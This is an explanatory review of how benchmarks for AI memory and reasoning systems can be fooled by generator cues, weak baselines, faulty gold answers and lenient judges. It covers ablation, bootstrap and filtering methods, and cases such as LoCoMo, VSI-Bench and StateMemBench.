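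For a later component that reorders conflicting results, Pan banned labels such as "current" and "stale" from the input, along with any feature that identifies the gold answer by itself. The component learns only from which result was right. These rules are sensible, but on a synthetic benchmark the generator also produces the right results, so the component could still learn cues in their wording. A useful comparison is a model never trained on the generator's output, like the ready-made contradiction model in Pan's test of replaced facts.

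Another sign is a field that only the generator would supply. A flag for the latest version is an obvious example. Dates are less clear-cut, because real messages carry the time they were sent, but a system usually has to work out the exact date of each event they describe. RECON's case files begin every entry with the day, time, document type and author. Arya warns that someone who knew the benchmark's internal format could extract the structure and exploit it without reasoning about the story. Researchers can test for this by removing the field or replacing it with whatever a system could extract from ordinary text.

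Failure on text from another source also suggests that a rule depends on the generator. Qin and Lu tested P-Mem on templated messages such as "Update: the mug has been moved from the shelf to the desk". It stores the new location as each message arrives, which is how the generator defines the answer. After eight moves it was right every time, while a system that searched the messages afterwards was right 25% of the time. On the changed facts in LongMemEval's chats, where people mention updates in passing, storing values on arrival did worse than searching.

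A lower score on harder text would prove little, since nearly any system would lose points. The change in which method scores higher is stronger evidence, but the phrasing of the updates can't explain all of that change. When Qin and Lu had a model rewrite single updates as two-step descriptions, P-Mem still got 92.9% right. The templates also always use the same name for each object, while the chats vary the names, and P-Mem's trouble with that variation may matter more than the phrasing.

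## Testing whether a gain comes from the claimed mechanism

Reporting only the overall gain of 0.27 on V142 would have hidden two causes: ranking by event time on undated questions and Pan's hand-written filter on dated ones. Researchers can look for such causes before they publish, and most of the comparisons take little work once the benchmark is running.

### The procedure

An arm is one system or variant in a comparison.

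1. State in advance what the mechanism predicts for each slice. A mechanism for handling time should help most on questions that depend on time.
2. Run simple arms on the same questions: a recency rule, a position rule, a partial-input model, a keyword search and an oracle. Use the same answering model and scoring for all of them. Part of SimpleStream's lead over HERMES, for example, came from a newer model.
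3. Tune the simple arms as carefully as the system, on the same development data.
4. Remove the mechanism, retrain and test again. Switching a part off without retraining can exaggerate its importance, because the rest of the system has learned to depend on it.
5. Compare the arms question by question, with a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Report each slice separately, with its number of questions.

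| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple arm matches the system | The score is no evidence for the mechanism | Whether the system follows the same rule |
| Removing the mechanism hurts most where predicted | The mechanism probably works as claimed | Whether it does so on other data |
| Removing it hurts as much or more elsewhere | The part helps, but not for the stated reason | What the part does |
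| Removing it changes nothing | This test doesn't need it | Whether harder questions would |
| A partial-input model scores well | The test allows a shortcut | Whether full systems take it |
| A partial-input model scores at chance | This model found no cue in that part | Cues that combine several parts |

### ConvMemory's temporal window

Pan put ConvMemory through much of this procedure on LoCoMo. The model takes the 500 messages most similar to a question and reorders them. It was trained to imitate a cross-encoder, a larger and slower model that reads the question and a message together. One part, the temporal window, covers five messages at a time and lets a message's score depend on its neighbours in the list. The list is ordered by similarity, not time, but Pan had supposed that messages from the same period tend to be close together in it, so the window would capture information about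 time indirectly.

If the gain comes from the claimed mechanism, removing the window should hurt performance most on questions that link several facts through time. Pan trained the model with and without the window, using five random seeds, and automatically sorted the questions into groups.

| Questions | Recall@10 lost without the window | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.038 | 0.031 to 0.045 |
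| Replaced facts | 0.041 | 0.022 to 0.060 |
| Time required | 0.025 | 0.014 to 0.036 |
| Multi-hop temporal | 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |
| Hard, non-temporal | 0.084 | 0.065 to 0.104 |
| Other | 0.087 | 0.067 to 0.105 |

The window helps, but the pattern is the reverse of the prediction. A significant loss on one slice and an insignificant loss on another don't prove that the two losses differ, so it helps to compare them directly. The losses on the hard non-temporal and the multi-hop temporal questions differ by 0.074. If the two slices share no questions, the intervals in the table imply a range of about 0.051 to 0.098 for that difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

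Pan concludes that the window mostly gives the model extra capacity, which helps on hard questions of many kinds, and leaves open whether it also learns something about time on replaced facts. This reading is sensible, but the report gives no starting scores for the slices in this test, and the multi-hop temporal questions may have had less room to improve. Replacing the window with a component of the same size that ignores neighbours would test the capacity explanation.

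The full model also needs retraining for a fair comparison. Its Recall@10 was 0.780 in an earlier evaluation but 0.743 when Pan retrained it for this test. Comparing the old 0.780 with the new score without the window, 0.705, would have roughly doubled the apparent effect.

### The paired bootstrap

The intervals in the table come from a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much a difference depends on the particular questions in the test:

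1. For each question, subtract one system's score from the other's.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the questions drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Suppose system A gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and system B gets 680. If A alone is right on 30 questions and B alone on 10, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If A alone is right on 160 and B alone on 140, the totals are the same, but the interval is about −1.4 to 5.4 points, and B could well be the better system. You can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

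Pairing also removes variation that affects both arms. In a smaller run with three seeds, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.023 for the full ConvMemory model's Recall@10, but only 0.005 for the drop in Recall@10 from removing the window.

The bootstrap assumes that the questions are independent, but on LoCoMo they are not. In the *ConvMemory v2* report, Pan pools 4,955 test questions from five seeds and warns that the result is not an interval for a single fixed test set. LoCoMo has only about 2,000 questions, so many must appear more than once, and the bootstrap counts each appearance as a separate question. If the test of the window used the same method, its intervals are probably too narrow, perhaps by a factor of 1.6. Even if widened that much, the interval for the gap between the two slices would stay above zero.

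All the questions also come from ten conversations. Resampling whole conversations, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did with their lists of facts, would better show how the result might change on new conversations, though ten is a small number to resample from.

### A tuned formula and a recency rule

Pan also tuned a formula that combines similarity, BM25 and terms for time and decay. It scored 0.723 in Recall@10, against 0.743 for ConvMemory and 0.535 for similarity search alone. The formula achieves about 91% of ConvMemory's gain over plain search. ConvMemory's lead of 0.020 over the formula is probably real, since its interval is 0.011 to 0.028. The lead is larger in MRR, at 0.057. Without the window, ConvMemory scores lower than the formula.

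In a separate experiment, Pan trained two kinds of small reranker from scratch, a recurrent network and a transformer, with no cross-encoder to imitate.

| Method | Recall@10 | MRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | 0.535 | 0.325 |
| Recency rule, no parameters | 0.532 | 0.411 |
| Small transformer | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.347 | 0.179 |
| ConvMemory | 0.750 | 0.561 |

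Both the recency rule and plain similarity search beat the two networks, so the result mainly shows that the networks had failed to learn the task. Comparing the first two rows is more informative about LoCoMo. The recency rule has almost the same Recall@10 as similarity search but a much higher MRR, which suggests that newer messages are more likely to be relevant on this benchmark.

ConvMemory is still useful, even though the claim about time failed. On LoCoMo, its Recall@10 of 0.780 falls between those of two large cross-encoders (0.762 and 0.808). On LongMemEval, it took about 41 milliseconds per question, while the stronger cross-encoder took 1,129.

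### Memory products on LoCoMo

LoCoMo has ten conversations between pairs of invented people, averaging about 26,000 tokens each. Language models wrote most of the dialogue. Companies that sell memory software have used 1,540 of LoCoMo's questions about these conversations to compare products. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's product against rivals and simpler methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and a language model judged them.

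| Method | Tokens given to the model | Score | Slowest 5% of answers took at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 26,031 | 72.9% | 17.1 s |
| Mem0 with a graph | 3,616 | 68.4% | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% | 1.4 s |
| Zep | 3,911 | 66.0% | 2.9 s |
| Best plain retrieval | about 512 | 61.0% | 1.9 s |

Putting the whole conversation in the prompt was the most accurate method, so the results are poor evidence that Mem0's way of extracting facts improves answers. They do support the claim that Mem0 keeps most of the accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

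In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Mem0's competitor Zep pointed to the full-history score and objected that Mem0's team had assigned both speakers the user role and put timestamps in the message text instead of the field meant for them. Zep's own run scored 75.1% after the company corrected an error in its first calculation. Hebb Mind, another competing project, reports on its *LoCoMo* page that Zep originally claimed 84%, that a separate recount came to 58.44%, and that Mem0 accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0.

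Letta, also a competitor, stored the conversations as files and let an agent search them. *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports a score of 74.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The agent could search repeatedly, by similarity as well as by text matching, so this is a stronger baseline than a single keyword search. It answered 17 more questions correctly than Mem0's full-history run, too small a difference to show which is better. Each company's product beat its rivals in that company's own test.

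University researchers Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since made a more independent comparison in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, using a plain retrieval baseline they built called RAW-RAG. It splits the conversation into 256-token pieces, finds the 128 most similar to the question, and uses a cross-encoder to pick the best 15. RAW-RAG scored 85.8% in a set-up matched to the one in Mem0's paper. Plain retrieval had scored 61.0% in that paper and 30.2% in a paper about another memory system, Nemori. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in all three cases.

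The large differences probably come from how much effort went into the baseline. Mem0's team retrieved at most two pieces of text, reasoning that more would cover the whole conversation. That is true of their largest pieces, at 8,192 tokens each, but three 256-token pieces would total only 768 tokens. Bao and colleagues found weak retrieval baselines in several of the 14 earlier works they reviewed, with oversized pieces, too few results or no reranking. On MemoryAgentBench, removing the reranker lowered RAW-RAG's score by 3.9 points (paired-bootstrap interval 2.1 to 5.8).

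Mem0 has a language model decide whether each new fact should update or delete an old one. Bao and colleagues also tested this step by replacing updates with additions and ignoring deletions, and the LoCoMo score rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. This is good evidence that the step doesn't help on LoCoMo. But as Zep notes, the benchmark lacks questions designed to test facts that change, where updating should matter most.

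Other work also finds that retrieval matters more than how a system writes its memories. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, average accuracy on LoCoMo ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across retrieval methods but varied by only 3 to 8 points across ways of storing the conversation. Raw text chunks did as well as or better than Mem0-style facts. The seven-layer memory in *ZenBrain* (2026) beat a flat one on LoCoMo only in a run with placeholder vectors. With real vectors, the flat memory scored higher.

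Full history is still worth running as a baseline. In *Memori* (2026), a vendor's paper, it scored highest, at 87.5%, while the vendor's own product scored 82.0%.

Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. *Memanto* (2026) reports a 20-point lead over Mem0 on LoCoMo, but its own result uses Gemini 3, while the Mem0 score comes from Mem0's paper, which used GPT-4o-mini. The lead therefore includes any advantage of the newer model.

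Papers can also use the same category name for different questions. Bao and colleagues noticed that Mem0's category scores average 62.1% when weighted by the usual numbers of questions, not the published 66.9%. The published totals for both versions of Mem0 match exactly if its "open-domain" category contains the 841 questions that others call single-hop, its "single-hop" category the 282 multi-hop questions, and its "multi-hop" category the 96 open-domain questions. If that is what happened, Mem0's 72.9% on "open-domain" questions should be compared with RAW-RAG's 94.6% on single-hop questions, not with the 73.6% in the open-domain column of Bao and colleagues' table.

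### Errors in LoCoMo's answers

penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the gold answers and found 99 errors in the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One gold answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. Another puts "last Saturday" on a Sunday. In 24 cases, the question or answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that is right about all of these would lose marks, and the audit puts the highest score for a perfect system at about 93.6%.

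A system can score above this limit. RAW-RAG scores 94.6% in its best configuration, so even if it got every sound question right, the judge must have accepted its answers to about 15 of the 99 faulty ones. Mem0 claims 92.5% in *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026). Near the limit, a higher score may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers.

Suppose two equally good systems each get credit for half of the faulty questions, independently of each other. Their scores would quite often differ by ten questions by chance, and one time in 20 by about 14 or more, which is 0.9 points. RAW-RAG leads the next-best systems on LoCoMo by 0.65 and 0.95 points. Systems that share an answering model will tend to agree on the faulty questions, so the real noise from this source is probably smaller, but ordinary sampling error adds to it.

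The judge is a further problem. penfieldlabs had a model write a deliberately wrong answer to every question, on the right topic, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors such as a wrong name or date, but it let through nearly two-thirds of the vague answers. penfieldlabs concludes that differences in score below 63% can't be interpreted, which doesn't follow. If a system is right on a share q of the questions and the judge accepts a share a of its wrong answers, its score is

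q + (1 − q)a.

If the judge accepts the same fraction a of wrong answers from two systems, it shrinks the gap between them to 1 − a times its true size but can't create one. If a differs, the judge can create a gap between equally accurate systems. For example, two systems that are both right 70% of the time would score 89% and 73% if all of the first system's errors were vague (a = 0.63) and all of the second's were specific (a = 0.11).

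Using several judges guards against the quirks of one. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) used four judges on 100 LoCoMo questions, and its method came first with all four. In a paired bootstrap of the judges' average scores, its lead over the full history was barely significant (p = 0.047).

Small categories make these problems worse. LoCoMo's open-domain category has 96 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Penfield, in *Proposal*, calculates that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category can't be distinguished from noise. Researchers still use the benchmark in much the same form. In November 2026, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* reported results on the same 1,540 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

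### The limits of partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline that fails can give false reassurance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, demonstrates this with altered versions of SNLI. Each SNLI example has a premise, which describes a picture, and a hypothesis. The label says whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

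| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a model that sees the code word in only one sentence can't beat chance. The two code words together determine the label, so a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

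Dated questions in the home-city test have the same structure. Neither the question nor the history alone determines the city, so both partial-input baselines do badly, but the date-reading rule combines the question with the history and is always right.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber also looked for such combinations in the real SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. Adding the word "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction of the premise, apparently because people in such premises are usually smiling at a camera. The researchers call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. This reasoning is less convincing for their other example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys.

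The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because a partial-input baseline does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this on SNLI and δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 70% on SNLI with part of the input and 91% with all of it.

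They then took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, contradicts this. In the edited premise she rides it across the Sahara, so a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still predict contradiction and be wrong.

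On 300 edited examples from each dataset, the full model got about 73% right for SNLI and 76% for δ-SNLI, so it mostly followed the context. But when the label changed from neutral to entailment, its accuracy was only 42%, despite the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24.3%, which suggests that the edits had not introduced obvious new cues. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, since some examples were included because this model had given the old label.

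Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score suggests models might ignore the context but doesn't prove that they do. Qin and Lu's test with withdrawn updates does something similar for memory systems, because a store that keeps only the newest value can't restore the earlier one.

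## Repairing the generator and the test set

A builder who finds a cue can delete the questions that contain it or change the program that generated them. Deletion works on any finished test, but it leaves the generator unchanged, so models trained on data from the same source will still learn the cue. Deletion also can't add cases that the generator never produced. If every question in the home-city test is about the present, no subset of them tests memory for the past.

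### Deleting what a simple classifier can predict

The best-known deletion method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample, set that sample aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a vector.
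2. Split the examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on one part and record its predictions for the other. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, skipping any whose score is below a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a set minimum.

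An example that is held out 40 times and predicted correctly 36 times scores 0.9. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies a simpler version to questions about the order of events, with 20 rounds of training and a single cut at 0.8.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on a cue they had planted. They took points that no straight line could separate and gave 75% of them extra features that revealed the label, which let a linear classifier do well. After AFLite removed many of those points, the linear classifier failed again, but a non-linear one could still solve the task.

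On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and accuracy fell from 92% on the full data to 62% on the filtered data. Some of that drop is automatic, because AFLite deletes examples that are easy for a classifier, so tests on other data are better evidence. HANS contains sentence pairs that share many words but don't have the label this overlap suggests. On its three parts, a model trained on the filtered data scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%. The same model scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% when trained on all the data, and 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8% when trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. On most of the other outside tests, filtering changed the score by less than three points in either direction.

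AFLite's classifiers usually take the whole input, so an example may score high either because it contains a cue or only because it is easy.

### Iterative Bias Pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by scoring questions with the Test-set Stress-Test, whose models never see the video. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, has a loop like AFLite's:

1. Score every remaining question with a text-only model trained on the other folds.
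2. Stop if the highest score is at or below a threshold.
3. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the number removed reaches a preset budget.

The scoring has to be repeated because deleting questions changes which answers are common. Suppose that 60 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2", 25 have "3" and 15 have "4". Always answering "2" scores 60%. If a single pass deleted all 60 of those questions, always answering "3" would score 62.5% (25 of the remaining 40).

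Brown and colleagues released a repaired test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made with hand-written filters for each question type instead of this loop. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%, including many whose answer was close to the average size for that kind of object. The table gives scores for LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on questions from the same templates.

| Test set | Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
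| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | about 2,360 | – | – | 12.4 |
| Pruning loop within each question type | about 2,360 | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Pruning loop across question types | 4,130 | – | – | 12.4 |

The lower score without video was expected, since the filters targeted questions that a blind model could answer. The wider gap is more informative because random removal didn't produce it. The gap for Cambrian-S also grew from 19.2 to 26.0 under the filters but stayed at about 19.4 under random removal. The gap hardly changed for LLaVA-Video-7B before fine-tuning, presumably because the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts.

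The filters left plenty of patterns that a model could exploit. On the reduced test, fine-tuning still raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video by 11.7 points, compared with 18.8 on the original. Brown and colleagues didn't run the stress test again on the reduced set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns. The size filter could have created one, because if it removes objects close to the average size, a model can learn that the remaining answers are not close to the average.

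The repair also changed what the test measures. The filters deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy direction questions went from 4% of the test to 9%, and medium ones from 7% to 2%. Fewer than half the questions are left, so standard errors are about 1.5 times as large. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the reduced set as a separate test, not a replacement for the original.

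Which questions get removed also depends heavily on the detector. The language model flagged 200 questions and the random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. A builder who deletes only the questions one detector flags may leave most of those another would have flagged.

### Five fixes to one generator

Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, describe what they found wrong with their own generator. Their benchmark, the Temporal Generalization Test, has 20 sets of 96 facts about invented people. The facts range from ephemeral ones, such as today's plan, to stable ones, such as an occupation. Questions follow at five delays, from immediately to 60 sessions later, and a system has to give the fact and judge whether it still holds. The builders made five changes before their reported runs:

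1. One question template named the value it was asking about, so 104 of 1,200 questions contained their own answer. The new template asks only whether something has changed, and a program rejects any rewording that includes the answer.
2. The 20 sets drew on only five pools of facts. Each set now has its own pool.
3. The generator often asked about the same fact several times within a set. It now avoids repeats until it has used every fact of that type, which raised the share of distinct questions from about 65% to an average of 96%.
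4. At the two shortest delays, every fact was still valid. The generator now adds six questions per set about facts that have already expired.
5. The program that validates each new dataset now checks for all these faults.

The reused pools wouldn't have changed any system's average much, but they would have made it look more certain than it was. If sets from the same pool gave identical results, 20 sets would give only as much information as five, and the true standard error would be twice the reported one. The fourth change lowered the score of a rule that calls every fact valid, from 70.0% (42 of 60 questions) to 63.6% (42 of 66).

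A stronger rule still works after the audit. Apart from the six added questions, validity depends only on the type of fact and the delay. Each question names an attribute, such as occupation or current location, and each attribute belongs to one type. A rule that combines the attribute with the number of sessions elapsed would therefore judge validity correctly for 60 of every 66 questions, or 91%, without reading any stored fact. The published trivial baselines use the delay at most. A language model with no access to the facts scored 95.2% on validity, compared with 82.3% for ScrubJay-MEM, the memory system that Bhandari and colleagues propose. Even a random control scored 84.1%, so the small model that judged the answers may have been lenient.

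ScrubJay-MEM sorts facts into four types that closely match the generator's and lets them fade at different rates, so it may work as an oracle-equivalent detector. Bhandari and colleagues reply that removing the fading lowers their main measure of generalisation from 0.108 to 0.019. That ablation can show that the fading affects the score, but not that the types would suit text from another source. The measure is also hard to interpret, because the paper treats positive values as good, yet the formula as printed gives a positive value when accuracy at an unseen delay is below the average for neighbouring delays.

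### Facts first, and questions from several dates

A builder can also weaken a cue by asking about more of the history. Spencer, whose generator draws every fact and its dates before any text is written, tried this with a second, longer set of histories. This set covers nine weeks and has questions as of weeks 3, 6 and 9, some of them about the earliest material.

On the shorter histories, a model that saw only the latest 1,800 or so tokens of events got 73.0% right, compared with 97.9% for the full history. On the longer ones, this recency window scored between 42.9% and 66.4%, depending on the week, and at week 9 it answered only 17 of 54 questions about the earliest material. The ranking of the memory systems also changed. At week 3, a summary with a fixed size limit scored 81.2% and a graph of facts scored 75.9%. At week 9, the summary scored 78.4% and the graph 90.4%, because the summary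 had dropped old material to stay within its limit.

Choosing the facts first doesn't prevent them from repeating. In Spencer's longer set, users of the same type share an outline of facts about work, and four of the six users belong to one type. This resembles the reused pools in the Temporal Generalization Test, and Spencer lists drawing these facts separately as the next repair.

### Traps for lazy readers

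*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting trivial baselines inside the generator. Its benchmark, StateMemBench, starts each scenario as a list of symbolic events, such as a new rule, a changed value or a withdrawn decision. One program replays all the events to compute the gold answer. Several "lazy readers" answer the same question by simple rules, such as returning the most recent mention, the most frequent value or a stated total. If a lazy reader's answer differs from the gold answer, the scenario becomes a trap for that reader. A language model then writes the conversation.

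| Type of trap | Questions | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 116 | A firm decision no longer applies because a later event has changed the situation |
| Sequence | 72 | A stated total goes out of date when one of its inputs changes |
| Salience | 51 | People mention a wrong candidate far more often than the right one |
| Compound | 44 | Several of these problems interact |
| Anti-trap | 39 | The earlier answer still holds, and a later mention shouldn't replace it |

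In one sequence trap, a user buys 10 snack packs a week and says that two weeks will take 20. Later the user cuts the amount to 7 a week and asks how many packs a two-week trip needs. The last-write rule, applied to the two-week total, returns 20, but the right answer is 14, twice the newest weekly amount. The trap defeats a lookup of the newest total, but solving it still requires finding the newest weekly amount.

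Fan and colleagues don't report scores for the lazy readers, although each one by design fails the traps built for it. The table shows how search methods and memory systems did when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers. StateMem, the system Fan and colleagues propose, records which facts depend on which and, when a fact changes, flags those that depend on it.

| Method | All | Status | Sequence | Salience | Compound | Anti-trap |
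| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 14.9% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 64.1% |
| BM25 | 14.3% | 3.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 2.3% | 87.2% |
| Similarity search | 20.5% | 8.6% | 18.1% | 0% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 10.3% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 2.3% | 94.9% |
| A-Mem | 19.9% | 6.0% | 26.4% | 0% | 2.3% | 94.9% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 30.2% | 34.7% | 21.6% | 27.3% | 87.2% |

A rule that always kept the earlier answer would get the 39 anti-traps right and, if it failed everything else, would score 12% overall. BM25 and the full history score only slightly above that. However, the selection process exaggerates the contrast between the columns, because Fan and colleagues kept an ordinary trap only if Claude Haiku 4.5 usually failed it when given the full conversation, and an anti-trap only if Haiku usually got it right.

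The repair also introduces a new cue, because the tempting answer is wrong for 283 of the 322 questions. Each question has a hidden pool of three or four plausible answers. A rule that could reconstruct the pool, discard the most prominent candidate and guess among the rest would score between 29% and 44%, about the same as StateMem. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that StateMem counters the same lazy readers that produced the traps, and they treat its lead on this benchmark as an upper bound.

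An experiment suggests that the traps are much less effective when a model can write before answering. The scores above come from models with reasoning switched off. On a mixed set of 60 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 28.3% with Mem0's search results. It scored 56.7% when given the whole conversation and asked to write a short summary first. It scored 71.7% with a third prompt, which asked it to trace each change and apply four rules, including "later supersedes earlier" and an instruction to recompute totals. These rules closely match the traps, so part of the last 15-point gain may come from knowing how the benchmark works. On LongMemEval, the scores were 58.3% with the summary prompt and 60.0% with the rules prompt.

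### Pairs that differ in one message

StateMemBench tests both updating an answer and keeping it, but in separate scenarios. A benchmark builder can also test both with a pair of items that differ in a single message, and give credit only if a system gets both items right.

In an invented pair, Ilse tells a choir in April that it will rehearse in the school hall. In May, Ilse moves rehearsals to the library. The two items differ only in the message for June:

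| Item | June message | Where does the choir rehearse now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Whoever left an umbrella in the school hall in April, I have it." | The library |
| 2 | "The library is closing for repairs, so we're back in the school hall." | The school hall |

The first June message should leave May's answer unchanged, and the second should change it. A rule that returns the most recently mentioned place answers "the school hall" both times, and a rule that ignores June answers "the library" both times. Each rule gets half the items right but never both items in a pair. The same is true of any rule that relies only on features the two items share, such as the question, the number of messages or the earlier history, because it gives both items the same answer when the correct answers differ.

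VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, applies the idea by pairing a question with two pictures that lead to different answers, as Brown and colleagues note in their review of earlier repairs. I-RAVEN instead removes its cue by balancing the options within each question. VSC-Repeat and StaleBench's short names use only changes that should not affect the answer. These can expose a shortcut, but a system that never updates anything would pass, so a test also needs changes that affect the answer.

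With pairing, the wording of the changed message can become a cue if, for example, every real move contains "back in" and no harmless message does. The builder has to vary the wording of both kinds of message and then run a baseline on the changed messages alone.

### Can a builder remove every cue?

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that a builder can't remove every statistical cue to the answer from logical reasoning problems. Each problem in its set, SimpleLogic, gives facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a statement that either follows from them or doesn't. The adjectives carry no meaning outside the rules, and one template produces all the text.

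They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on problems from two generators. The first draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The second decides at random which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either generator can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The table's columns give accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs.

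| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Truth first, altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

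Correct reasoning would work equally well on both kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues also showed that BERT had enough capacity by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. They conclude that BERT had learned statistical patterns in each generator's data during training.

One such pattern is that a statement is more likely to be provable in a problem with many rules, because adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. In the rules-first data, "true" is the right answer to well over half the problems with more than 40 rules. Zhang and colleagues balanced this cue so that "true" and "false" were about equally common for any number of rules up to 80. But other cues remain, such as the average number of ways to prove a statement, and balancing them all at once quickly becomes impractical. Ten features with ten values each have 10 billion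 combinations, far more than the 560,000 problems in each of the two datasets.

The argument is convincing for data drawn by any natural random process, though it doesn't rule out a deliberately constructed exception. It is less damaging for tests than for training. If the systems under test score 90%, a builder can tolerate a cue that lifts guessing accuracy from 50% to 55%, as long as the report states both figures. If the cue lifts guessing accuracy to 88%, a score of 90% is only two points above the baseline.

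More recent results fit this view. Filtering left learnable shortcuts in VSI-Bench and in Shin and colleagues' video questions, though Ellis and colleagues did remove one specific shortcut from SMAC by randomising each battle. BERT is small by current standards and answers without writing out steps, so its accuracies in SimpleLogic are a poor guide to current models, but the design of the experiment is still useful. A builder can write a second generator for the same task that draws the hidden state in a different order, then check whether a system trained on one generator's output keeps its score on the other's.
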